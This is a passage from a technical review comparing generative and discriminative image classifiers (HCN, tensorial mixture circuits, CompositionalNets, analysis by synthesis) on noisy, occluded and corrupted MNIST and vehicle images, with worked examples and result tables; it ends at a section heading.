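*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* also provides evidence that architecture can matter. It compares CNNs with a detailed simulation of the first visual area of the brain's cortex. All the models learned from clean MNIST digits, and the simulation was substantially more robust to Gaussian noise in the test digits. Because the simulation contains internal noise, the researchers tested whether this explained its robustness by setting random values inside the CNNs to 0 during training, which barely helped them. The simulation is not a generative classifier, so a model can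 resist noise better than a CNN without learning to generate digits.

### Binary weights as an explanation

A made-up example shows how binary weights could protect a classifier from noise. Suppose ten pixels are always on in class A and always off in class B. On clean images, a classifier that looks at only one of these pixels makes no mistakes, and neither does one that counts all ten equally. If noise then flips each pixel with probability 0.2, the first is wrong 20% of the time. The second is wrong about 2% of the time, when more than five pixels flip or in half of the cases where exactly five do.

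Discriminative training does not usually rely on just one pixel. The penalty on large weights in the synthetic experiment, for instance, would spread the weight evenly over ten equally useful pixels. But in a sample of 40 digits per class, some pixels separate the classes better than others by chance, and discriminative training can give those pixels large weights. The HCN can't favour one included pixel over another, because each of its weights is either 0 or 1.

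It seems less important that the weights are never negative. Negative weights in a CNN can let extra ink lower the correct class's score, but raising a wrong class's score by the same amount has the same effect, because the label depends only on the difference between scores. In a network with several layers, negative weights can also change which position max-pooling selects, so they may still have some influence.

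If equal weighting is the main cause, a CNN with binary weights and discriminative training should be about as robust as the HCN. Methods for training such networks existed by 2015, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cite one as evidence that binary weights save memory and computation, but they don't report using it as a control on MNIST. They also don't say whether the CNN with the HCN's functional form in the synthetic experiment had binary weights, so even the sevenfold difference there could be partly due to the HCN's binary weights.

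### Why generative training can help when data are scarce

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, give the standard argument that a generative classifier can do better with few examples. They compare naive Bayes, which is generative, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. With binary pixels x₁, …, xₙ and two classes T and F, both can choose a class by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels:

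naive Bayes: Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ|T) / p(xᵢ|F) ] + log [ p(T) / p(F) ]

logistic regression: Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + θ

Naive Bayes treats the pixels as independent within each class and estimates each p(xᵢ|y) by counting how often that pixel is on in the class's training images. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to separate the classes.

With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error possible for a weighted sum. Naive Bayes also uses a weighted sum, so it can't do better, and it usually does worse because it wrongly assumes that pixels are independent within each class. But to get near its limit, logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of pixels, n, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n.

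The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately. After m examples of a class, the chance that one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). There are 2n estimates, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most

4n · exp(−2ε²m)

For 784 pixels, keeping every estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 552 examples per class. Doubling the number of pixels adds only 35.

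Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate labels, because a small error in the sum can change the label if the sum is close to zero. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that the sum is seldom close to zero. This holds if many pixels carry information about the class and the pixels are independent within each class, though they call that independence unrealistic. They also ran both methods on 15 datasets, including two pairs of handwritten digits (0s against 1s and 2s against 3s), and report strong support for two regimes, with naive Bayes more accurate when there are few training examples and logistic regression more accurate when there are many.

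Ng and Jordan's analysis of logistic regression assumes that training minimises the number of mistakes, but engineers usually minimise a smoother loss. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis to that loss and confirms that logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to n. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and doubted that the two regimes appear reliably. The original conclusion is still common. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025), for example, says to expect naive Bayes to do better only when samples are small.

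The argument fits the HCN's synthetic experiment well, since the generative model had a clear lead after 100 images. It fits the MNIST experiment less well. Ng and Jordan's result concerns test images of the same kind as the training images, and on clean MNIST digits the HCN did worse than the CNN. Perhaps 400 digits were enough for the CNN to overtake the HCN. Also, unlike naive Bayes and logistic regression, the HCN and the CNN in that experiment were not closely matched. The bound is too loose to be useful at this scale, because with 40 examples per class it guarantees only that every estimate is within 0.37 of the true probability.

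Scarce data could still have widened the gap on corrupted digits. With more examples, fewer pixels would separate the classes by chance, and the CNN might learn to spread its weights over more of the digit. Mu and Gilmer's CNN, trained on the full MNIST set, has an error of 8.2% on zigzags and 1.9% on dotted lines, far below the 55.8% that the CNN here has on line clutter. The corruptions and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but judging by these figures, a CNN trained on 400 digits is probably a weak example of discriminative training.

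Augmentation could also have strengthened the CNN. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues don't list it among the options they tried, although adding slightly shifted or rotated copies is a standard way to enlarge a training set of 400 digits. Adding flipped pixels to the training images would probably have removed much of the gap on noise, since training alterations help most when they resemble the test corruption, but it would have broken the rule against corrupted training images.

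### Replications and successors

No published study appears to have repeated the HCN's corruption test, either with 400 digits or with all 60,000. One likely reason is the time and memory that training requires. Both grow in proportion to the number of images, so the 17 hours and 150 gigabytes needed for 400 digits would become about 106 days and 22,500 gigabytes for the full training set.

The online version of the HCN avoids the memory problem. After each small batch, it keeps only its beliefs about the weights, and starts the next batch with

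new starting belief = λ · (belief after the last batch) + (1 − λ) · (original belief)

where λ controls how slowly old evidence fades. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tried it on 3,000 images of scattered letters, in batches of five with λ = 0.95. With those settings, the accumulated evidence never amounts to more than about 20 batches, or 100 images. Learning from all of MNIST would therefore probably need larger batches or a λ closer to 1. They report no classification results for this version.

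Dedieu and colleagues removed more of the practical obstacles in 2023. Their method also uses max-product message passing to infer which causes are present in each image or document, but then adjusts continuous weights by gradient steps on small batches. They trained five-layer networks on collections of text, representing each text by the presence or absence of 10,000 words. In a test of recovering small patterns and their positions from binary images, the method reconstructed new images with an error of 2.96%, compared with 6.65% when they inferred the patterns and positions jointly, as the HCN does.

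They did not classify digits or test on corruptions absent from training. Their method recovered most of the hidden patterns on seven synthetic datasets, two of which contained deliberately disturbed observations. But the disturbance was in the training data, so those two datasets test whether the method can learn from noisy examples, whereas the HCN's corruption test measures whether parts learned from clean examples still work on noisy ones.

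The HCN's developers, then at the company Vicarious, introduced a different model, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), in 2017. It keeps the hierarchy of parts and pooling but represents an object's outline separately from its surface, and adds sideways connections that keep neighbouring pieces of an outline consistent. The RCN paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, reports that the model beat deep neural networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that the RCN's accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 66.6% across four styles of distorted-text puzzles designed to keep out automated programs. The company also made noisy and partly occluded versions of MNIST for the RCN paper.

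The RCN's results can't replace a repeat of the HCN test. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the RCN proposes objects in a first forward pass, then uses backward and sideways passes to separate them from the background and explain away false detections. If the RCN copes with clutter, those later passes may be the reason, and the HCN classifies without them.

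ORA, the model presented in *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, raises the same difficulty. It reconstructs the object it is attending to and uses the reconstruction as feedback to guide recognition. Its developers tested it on Mu and Gilmer's 15 corruptions. They expected the feedback to help most with corruptions that affect an object's shape, and the results largely confirmed this. Two of the three baselines were CNNs with the same kinds of layers as ORA's, and the two-layer CNN did better than the 18-layer one. Because ORA's feedback operates during recognition, its results are evidence for generating an explanation of the test image, not for the HCN's approach of learning weights generatively and then classifying in one pass.

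## Occluded and deleted regions: leaving them out or explaining them

Suppose a classifier looks at only three pixels, which are independent within each class. They are on with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 in class A and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 in class B, and the two classes are equally common. An image from class A has pixels 1 1 0, but damage blanks the first pixel, leaving 0 1 0. The label now depends on how the classifier treats the blank pixel.

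| Treatment of the damage | Score of A | Score of B | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pixel taken at face value | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084 | B |
| First pixel left out | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | A |
| Every pixel has a 0.2 chance of being a coin toss | 0.18 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.0986 | 0.66 × 0.42 × 0.34 = 0.0942 | A |

Leaving the pixel out works well but requires knowing which one to leave out. The method in the last row avoids this by allowing for the possibility that any pixel has nothing to do with the class, so each factor is 0.8 times the original probability plus 0.2 × 0.5. For the first pixel under A, that gives 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18.

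Bayes' rule then gives the probable location of the damage. If the image is an A, the probability that the first pixel was set by a coin toss is 0.1/0.18, or 56%. If it is a B, the probability is only 15%, because a blank first pixel is normal for a B.

This protection makes the model less certain about the undamaged image. A is 16 times as probable as B under the original model, but only about 9 times as probable when any pixel might be damaged. If the assumed rate of damage is below about 15.5%, B is still more probable than A on the damaged image.

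The HCN's noisy channel accounts for stray pixel flips, but the model still penalises the correct template for every ink pixel missing from a hidden region. Its lead over the CNN was only 1.8 points on patches and 3.0 on deletion. Later models either leave out the damaged region or model something that could have caused the damage.

### Summing out missing pixels

Leaving out a pixel means adding up the probabilities of all its possible values. Under A, the first pixel is on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1, so its factor becomes 1. This sum is easy only because the pixels are independent. In a realistic model they depend on one another, and 500 missing binary pixels have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible completions.

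Most generative models based on neural networks cannot sum exactly over the possible values of missing pixels. Vicarious gives the example of the variational autoencoder, which trains a fast inference network alongside the generator. The inference network works only for a fixed set of observed pixels, so a different set requires a new network. Models that generate pixels in a fixed order can sum out some sets of pixels easily but not others.

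Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, designed a model in which the exact sum takes a single forward pass. They divide the image into N patches of 2×2 pixels that do not overlap. Each patch xᵢ comes from one of M Gaussian distributions, and dᵢ records which one. The probability of the image under class y is

P(X|y) = Σ P(d₁, …, d_N | y) · Πᵢ P(xᵢ | dᵢ)

where the sum runs over all combinations of d₁ to d_N. Their deeper MNIST model has M = 32. A 28×28 digit contains 196 patches, so a full table of the combinations would have about 10²⁹⁵ entries.

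They replace the table with a tree, in which each node's state sets the probabilities of the states in the 2×2 block of nodes below it. The sum then becomes a network, which they call a convolutional arithmetic circuit. Its layers alternate between weighted sums over channels and products over 2×2 windows, and the products replace max-pooling.

To leave out a patch, the circuit replaces all 32 of its likelihoods P(xᵢ|d) with 1, because each distribution adds up to 1 over all possible patches. The remaining operations are sums and products, so the output is exactly the probability of the visible patches. An ordinary CNN can't leave out a patch this way because it uses ReLUs and max-pooling. If a missing pixel is set to 0, the CNN processes it as black rather than missing.

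Sharir and colleagues prove that choosing the most probable class given the visible pixels is optimal for any pattern of damage, provided that the model's probabilities are right and the chance of a pixel going missing does not depend on its hidden value. Randomly placed squares meet the second condition, but erased ink does not. If only "on" pixels could disappear, a missing first pixel in the example must have been on, and the scores should be 0.576 for A and 0.036 for B. Leaving the pixel out still gives the right label, but it ignores the evidence that the pixel was on.

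### Why filling in the gap can fail

A discriminative classifier needs a complete image, so engineers often fill in the missing pixels first. Sharir and colleagues show that this can fail even if the filling-in step always finds the most probable completion.

In their example, one informative pixel is missing and three cases are almost equally common: class 0 with the pixel off, class 0 with it on, and class 1 with it on, which is very slightly more common than the other two. The pixel is most probably on, since it is on in two of the three cases. Given that it is on, class 1 is slightly more probable than class 0, so a classifier that fills in the most probable value always answers 1 and is right about a third of the time.

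Summing out the pixel gives class 0 a probability of about two-thirds. A classifier that always predicts class 0 is therefore right about two-thirds of the time, almost exactly as often as one given the pixel. Filling in the pixel treats a guess as an observation and ignores the possibility that the guess is wrong.

### Missing pixels on MNIST

Sharir and colleagues trained their models on complete digits and removed pixels only at test time, either independently or in randomly placed squares. They compared their models with a LeNet CNN that received filled-in images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "flow model" and "diffusion model" are two early image generators that they used to complete the digits.

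| Method | Nothing missing | 50% of pixels | 75% of pixels | 90% of pixels | One 16×16 square | Three 16×16 squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN, gaps set to 0 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 48.8 | 22.7 |
| CNN, gaps filled by flow model | 99.1 | 98.0 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 76.4 | 40.2 |
| CNN, gaps filled by diffusion model | 99.1 | 98.3 | 90.2 | 49.1 | 66.6 | 35.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.2 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 66.3 |
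| Shallow circuit | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.2 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 62.4 |
| Deep circuit | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 67.2 |

The deep circuit matches the CNN on complete digits and far outperforms it when much of the image is missing. The shape of the missing region matters more than its area. Hiding a third of the image with a single 16×16 square reduces the deep circuit's accuracy to 91.2%, about the same as deleting 90% of the pixels at random. A square can remove the only stroke that distinguishes two digits, whereas random deletion leaves some trace of every stroke.

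The nearest-neighbour method is the most informative rival to the deep circuit because it ignores missing pixels but has no model of how digits are generated. It compares the visible pixels with those of every training digit and takes a vote among the five closest. The deep circuit's lead over it grows from 2.4 points with 50% of pixels missing at random to 3.4 with 90%, but shrinks from 3.3 points with one square to 0.9 with three. Most of the deep circuit's advantage over the CNN under heavy damage therefore seems to come from ignoring the missing pixels, and its better model of digits adds only a few points.

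An earlier generative classifier, a type of deep Boltzmann machine, used an approximate sum and did worse than the model that used the exact one. Using a published graph, Sharir and colleagues estimated its accuracy at about 92% with three-quarters of the pixels missing and only 35% with nine-tenths missing. The two models differ in other ways too, so the exactness of the sum may not account for the whole gap.

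The circuit's training was only partly generative. Its loss adds a generative term, log P(X), weighted by 0.01 on MNIST, to the usual classification loss. The generative term may still have a substantial influence, because the log-probability of a whole image is usually much larger in magnitude than the classification loss. Training also left out random locations as regularisation, so the circuit was trained on images with gaps, though not in the test's patterns. Sharir and colleagues say that this helped only when few pixels were missing.

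They also trained CNNs on images with simulated gaps, using an extra input channel to mark the missing pixels. Each network did worse on patterns of missing pixels that differed from its training pattern, in line with the earlier evidence that training on one corruption transfers poorly to others.

A further test used digits with some ink erased, a case the optimality proof does not cover. The task was to tell two digits apart after training on 300 images of each. With 100 inked pixels deleted, the deep circuit averaged 93.9% accuracy over all pairs of digits, compared with 89.2% for a linear classifier built to resist deletion. The linear method also needed a separately trained classifier for each number of deleted pixels.

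In the main tests, every method that leaves out or fills in pixels receives a map of the gaps. Such a map might exist for a camera with known dead pixels, but not when a hand blocks part of a cup.

### Explaining an occluder as another object

When the location of the damage is unknown, a model can try to explain the unexpected pixels by finding something else in the scene that produced them. The recursive cortical network (RCN) looks for other complete objects. It represents objects and background separately, and Vicarious says it can describe a scene with several objects after training only on individual ones. An RCN can therefore assign a foreign line to another object if it has learned one that fits, whereas the HCN uses only one template per image.

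The RCN represents an object's contour separately from its surface, so it does not have to relearn a letter for each colour and texture.

Lateral connections keep neighbouring pieces of a contour from drifting apart. In the HCN, each part shifts independently within its pooling window, so a wide window allows a stroke to break into pieces. If two neighbouring pieces can each move up to three pixels left or right, there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of shifts. If a lateral connection requires the two shifts to differ by at most one pixel, only 19 remain. The whole contour can still move three pixels, but its pieces have to move together. Such constraints should help with occlusion, because the visible pieces on either side of a gap limit where the hidden piece can be.

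The forward pass may propose two objects that account for the same contour. These objects compete in the backward pass, and a false object loses support once others account for its contours. In *A generative model for vision*, George describes recognition, segmentation and reasoning about occlusion as results of the same message passing, so no separate network has to learn to find the occluder.

George credits the model with "excellent generalization and occlusion-reasoning capabilities", but the accuracies in Vicarious's own account are for distorted-text puzzles, not for its occluded and noisy digits. A model tuned to one style of puzzle reached up to 90% accuracy, compared with 57% to 67% for a single general model. In another test, Vicarious changed the spacing between letters. CNNs trained on the puzzles performed poorly after even small changes, while the RCN remained accurate as the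 spacing increased.

These results support the claim that the RCN can separate a letter from its surroundings. They are indirect evidence about hidden regions, since a crowded letter is often complete. Text is also easier for the RCN than a car behind an arbitrary object, because the shapes around a letter are other letters that the RCN has been trained on.

### A switch between object and occluder

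A simpler approach needs no model of the particular occluder. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) took a CNN trained on photographs and replaced its final classification layers with a generative model that includes a general-purpose occluder model. The generative part of the resulting CompositionalNet models the CNN's features, so it doesn't have to predict pixels.

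The CNN turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors. Let fᵢ be the vector at position i, scaled to length 1. The model has a shared dictionary of typical vectors μₖ, which tend to match recognisable patterns such as the top of a bicycle wheel. The probability of fᵢ under entry k is proportional to exp(σ μₖ·fᵢ), so it is highest when the two vectors point the same way. A class y then has the probability

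p(F|y) = Πᵢ Σₖ αᵢₖ · p(fᵢ|k)

where αᵢₖ is how often entry k should appear at position i for that class. For a car seen from the side, the wheel entries have high values near the bottom corners. Each class has four such arrangements, which mostly correspond to different viewpoints.

Without protection against occluders, a few hidden positions could outweigh all the visible ones in this formula. Kortylewski and colleagues set σ to 30, so if an occluder changes one vector and its match with the expected entry falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability at that position drops by a factor of e¹⁵, or more than three million.

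The occluder model limits this loss. It uses the same dictionary but has no spatial arrangement, so it gives the probability of each feature vector turning up anywhere in an ordinary scene. There are five versions, learned by clustering features from photographs that contain none of the target objects. Some of them suit plain surfaces and others suit textured ones. At every position, the network keeps the better of the two explanations:

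score(y) = Σᵢ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the log-probability that the object is visible at position i and produces fᵢ, and Oᵢ is the log-probability that an occluder is there and produces fᵢ. The network calculates this score for all four arrangements and keeps the highest. Positions where Oᵢ is larger than Eᵢ form a map of the occluder. The whole calculation takes one forward pass, without the backward pass that the RCN uses.

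This is close to the coin-toss row of the three-pixel example, but it takes the larger of two terms instead of adding them, which can change the label. With a 0.2 chance of damage, keeping the larger term gives A 0.0410 and B 0.0430, so the label is B. It would be A only if the assumed chance were above about 0.208. Kortylewski and colleagues also fix the probability of occlusion in advance, so a poor choice could lead to errors when two classes have similar scores.

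### Accuracy by occlusion level

Their main test uses photographs of vehicles from the PASCAL3D+ dataset, partly covered with white boxes, boxes of noise, textured boxes or cut-out natural objects. All the models were trained on the vehicles without these occluders. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended article also titled *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, added newer CNNs to the comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of occluder.

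| Model | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 66.3 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 97.5 | 89.2 | 59.5 |
| TDAPNet | 99.3 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 83.2 |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16, last layer | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 83.8 |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16, two layers | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 89.4 |
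| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 99.7 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 85.5 |

The CompositionalNets lose no accuracy on complete vehicles, unlike an earlier model from the same group, which modelled a simplified binary version of the features and scored only 92.1% on those vehicles. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, the CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt is 26 points more accurate than ResNeXt. Of the three ordinary CNNs, ResNeXt is the most accurate on complete vehicles but the least accurate on the most heavily hidden ones.

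TDAPNet uses feedback instead of an explicit occluder model. Its higher layers send attention signals back to the lower ones to mask out features that seem to belong to an occluder. It does as well as the CompositionalNet that uses only VGG-16's last convolutional layers, so a network can get most of this benefit without a generative occluder model.

Combining two layers helps because they are weaker on different kinds of occluder. With 60–80% of the vehicle behind white boxes, features from the last group of layers give 90.1% accuracy and those from the group before it give 86.3%. With natural objects as occluders, the last group gives 72.8% and the earlier group 88.1%. Higher-layer features draw on larger areas of the picture, so an irregular occluder can contaminate the features at many positions that are mostly visible. The two-layer model scores 91.7% with white boxes and 88.4% with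 natural objects.

The CompositionalNets also locate occluders without being trained to. They locate white and noise-filled boxes better than textured ones, and do worst on natural objects. Kortylewski and colleagues measured this only on images that each model labelled correctly, so the result does not show whether bad occlusion maps often cause labelling mistakes.

### The effect of the generative loss

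The extended article includes a comparison that the HCN's MNIST test lacked. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues trained the same CompositionalNet, with the same ResNeXt features and occluder switch, using different losses. One loss rewards correct labels, while two generative losses reward dictionary entries and arrangements that make the training features probable.

| Training | Nothing hidden (%) | 60–80% hidden (%) | Mean of all 13 conditions (%) |
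| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values from clustering | 98.1 | 74.5 | 87.0 |
| Label loss only | 99.5 | 61.8 | 84.4 |
| Label loss and arrangement loss | 99.6 | 80.0 | 90.1 |
| Label loss and dictionary loss | 99.9 | 83.0 | 93.0 |
| All three losses | 99.7 | 85.5 | 94.1 |

Training on labels alone improved accuracy on complete vehicles but removed much of the network's initial robustness. The network ended up hardly better than the ordinary ResNeXt, whose mean is 83.4%, even with the occluder switch still in place. A likely reason is that the switch compares two probabilities, and training on labels alone doesn't require them to be accurate. If the object model assigns a misleading probability to a hidden wheel, the switch makes the wrong choice.

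This is good evidence that a generative loss can matter when the architecture stays the same. The evidence applies to a model that combines the generative loss with a discriminative one and gets its features from a discriminative CNN.

### Real occluders and practice with occlusion

The second test uses MS-COCO images of everyday scenes in which real objects stand in front of the vehicles. Some models trained only on complete vehicles, while others also trained on images with pasted-on occluders. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

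| Training images | Model | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL3D+, complete | VGG-16 | 97.8 | 86.8 | 79.1 | 60.3 |
| PASCAL3D+, complete | TDAPNet | 98.0 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 74.0 |
| PASCAL3D+, complete | ResNeXt | 98.7 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 75.3 |
| PASCAL3D+, complete | CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 98.8 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 87.7 |
| MS-COCO, complete | ResNeXt | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 |
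| MS-COCO, complete | CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| MS-COCO, with pasted occluders | ResNeXt | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| MS-COCO, with pasted occluders | CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 99.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 91.8 |

TDAPNet's large advantage over ResNeXt on artificial occluders disappears on real ones. The CompositionalNet still leads ResNeXt, but by less. At the heaviest occlusion level, its lead is 12 points instead of 26, mostly because ResNeXt performs much better on real occluders than on artificial ones.

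Pasting occluders onto the training images nearly closes the gap. The network without an occluder model then averages 94.1% over the four occlusion levels and the one with it 95.0%, compared with 88.5% and 94.8% when both are trained on complete MS-COCO vehicles. At the heaviest level, the remaining difference, 89.0% against 91.8%, is two photographs out of 73. An engineer who expects occlusion can therefore get almost the same benefit from augmentation. The occluder model is more useful if the rules exclude occluded training images or if nobody thought to include them.

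Even the models in the "complete" rows had probably seen occlusion, because their CNNs were first trained on ImageNet, whose photographs include partly hidden objects. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues suspect that ResNeXt learned some tolerance of natural occlusion there, and that this tolerance transfers less well to artificial boxes. They found that CompositionalNets built on residual networks are most robust when they combine this tolerance with the ability to locate the occluder.

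### More classes and larger models

Vehicles are an easy case, with few classes and rigid shapes. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues also tried up to 100 ImageNet classes, covering the test images with objects cut from MS-COCO. Here the rival ResNeXt had trained with CutOut, an augmentation that blanks out random squares, while the CompositionalNet had trained on unaltered images. These are the results for 100 classes, using the larger of two dictionaries:

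| Share of object hidden | ResNeXt with CutOut (%) | CompositionalNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| 20–40% | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| 40–60% | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| 60–80% | 10.5 | 16.0 |

They call the results very promising. That seems generous, since the CompositionalNet mislabels 44% of the objects at the mildest level of occlusion and loses 2.9 points on complete ones. On vehicles, its error rate at that level was about 1%. The scores on complete objects may also be too high for both models, because the test crops appear to come from ImageNet's training photographs, which the underlying CNN would already have seen in pretraining.

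Occlusion is harder to handle with more classes because fewer visible parts are unique to one class. A wheel rules out a boat, for example, but fur could belong to dozens of animals. Animals' parts also move relative to one another, and four fixed arrangements per class cannot cover many poses. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues expect gains from modelling animals better.

Discriminative models have improved a great deal since these tests. In the 2025 LAION-C experiments, the web-trained EVA-G beat ResNet-50, a baseline in the CompositionalNet tests, by about 60 points on photographs covered in geometric shapes and 46 on those covered in stickers. A 26-point lead over ResNeXt is therefore weak evidence of how an explicit occluder model would compare with the best current classifiers.

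A fair comparison would also have to control for the background. LAION-C leaves it partly visible, while the CompositionalNet classification tests crop most of it away. To find objects in larger scenes, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues model the background separately and give it an adjustable weight. In one example, reducing that weight from 0.5 to 0.2 helped the model locate an occluded airplane more accurately, because it relied less on the surrounding sky.

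## One generative model per class: analysis by synthesis

Analysis by synthesis (ABS) works directly on pixels, whereas the CompositionalNets score features extracted by a discriminative CNN. ABS has a separate image generator for each of the ten digits and labels an image by finding the generator that can reproduce it best. Schott, Rauber and colleagues designed ABS to resist adversarial changes (*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, 2018). Mu and Gilmer then tested it on corruptions that were not designed to fool it.

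### How ABS labels a digit

Each generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder trained only on images of one digit. The encoder compresses an image x into a probability distribution over codes z, each made up of eight numbers. The decoder turns a code back into an image.

The probability of x under digit y adds up the contributions of all possible codes, which would take far too long to compute. Training therefore raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

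log p(x|y) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL[ q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ]

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and E is the average over that distribution. The first term is high if the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a standard bell curve for each of the eight numbers.

At test time, Schott and colleagues drop the encoder, because it is itself a neural network that small changes to the image can mislead. ABS instead searches for the best code under each digit:

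score(y) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant

G_y(z) is the image that digit y's decoder draws from code z, and ‖G_y(z) − x‖² is the sum of its squared pixel differences from x. The assumed pixel error, σ, sets how heavily those differences count. The second term is what remains of the divergence when the spread of the code distribution is fixed. The search goes as follows:

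1. For each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the highest score.
2. It improves that code with 50 gradient steps, which change the code but not the decoder's weights.
3. It compares the ten final scores and picks the digit with the highest.

This infers latent variables, as the HCN does, so it does not count as retraining. ABS also converts the scores into probabilities, adding a small constant to each class so that an image unlike any digit gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten. The constant lowers the model's confidence without changing the label.

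*Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data using Semi-Supervised Autoencoders* (2021) gives some support for not relying on an encoder. It compares its own inference method with passing noisy, masked and blurred MNIST digits through a trained encoder, and reports significantly higher accuracy for its method on noisy digits.

### Why small changes move the scores gradually

Suppose the closest image that the correct digit's generator can draw is at distance d_A from x, and the closest that a rival generator can draw is at distance d_B. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences. If someone changes x by a distance ε, d_A can grow by at most ε and d_B can shrink by at most ε. Leaving aside the code term, the label is therefore safe as long as

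ε < (d_B − d_A) / 2

With d_A = 4 and d_B = 7, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the label. A change of size ε lowers the correct digit's score by at most (ε·d_A + ε²/2)/σ², so the score never drops suddenly. A CNN has no comparable built-in limit, because large weights in successive layers can magnify a small change.

Schott and colleagues calculated a bound that includes the code term and assumes the search finds the best code. It guarantees that the label stays the same for changes of up to 0.69 on average, measured by Euclidean distance. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, so the average guarantee does not cover even one flipped pixel. A line of 20 white pixels across a black background is a change of √20, or about 4.5.

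The guarantee covers the worst possible change, but ABS tolerates much larger random changes. For each test digit, Schott and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of noise that changed the predicted label, and the table gives the median. "Binarised" means each pixel is first rounded to black or white.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise (distance) | Salt-and-pepper noise (pixels changed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
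| CNN | 5.2 | 44 |
| CNN, binarised | 3.4 | 44 |
| Nearest neighbour | most labels never changed | 161 |
| ABS | 10.9 | 182.5 |
| ABS, binarised | 5.6 | 158.5 |

ABS resists salt-and-pepper noise on about four times as many pixels as the CNN does, but the nearest-neighbour classifier, which only finds the most similar training digit, resists it on nearly as many as ABS. Much of ABS's resistance to random noise may therefore come from comparing whole images by distance, and less from learning how digits are made. The generators do make ABS more accurate on clean digits, at 99.0% compared with 96.9% for nearest neighbour.

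### Results on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer tested ABS and their plain CNN on the same 15 corruptions. The last column gives ABS's relative corruption error, with the CNN as the baseline.

| Corruption | ABS (%) | Plain CNN (%) | Relative corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.99 | 99.22 | |
| Zigzag | 96.19 | 91.79 | 0.38 |
| Dotted line | 98.46 | 98.09 | 0.47 |
| Impulse noise | 97.10 | 95.20 | 0.47 |
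| Brightness | 98.08 | 97.32 | 0.48 |
| Shear | 97.50 | 97.68 | 0.97 |
| Canny edges | 62.81 | 67.17 | 1.13 |
| Shifted digit | 50.24 | 56.33 | 1.14 |
| Rotation | 91.66 | 93.73 | 1.34 |
| Glass blur | 90.63 | 94.01 | 1.60 |
| Shot noise | 97.34 | 98.26 | 1.72 |
| Spatter | 95.20 | 97.76 | 2.60 |
| Motion blur | 82.45 | 93.67 | 2.98 |
| Scale | 86.19 | 96.01 | 3.99 |
| Fog | 52.14 | 91.68 | 6.21 |
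| Stripe | 24.39 | 91.47 | 9.63 |
| Mean of the 15 | 81.36 | 90.68 | 2.34 |

ABS is more accurate on four corruptions, but its lead is large only on zigzags, at 4.4 points. On the other three, it leads by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

Stripe and fog account for 45% of the sum of ABS's relative errors (15.8 of 35.1). Without them, ABS's relative mCE would fall from 234% to 148%, still well above the CNN's 100%, and its mean accuracy would trail the CNN's by 2.6 points instead of 9.3.

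Scaled and shifted digits may be difficult because the generators learned from digits of a standard size in a standard position, so they may be unable to draw a smaller or off-centre one. If no code reproduces the image, all ten scores come from poor matches.

### Why a zigzag does less harm than a stripe
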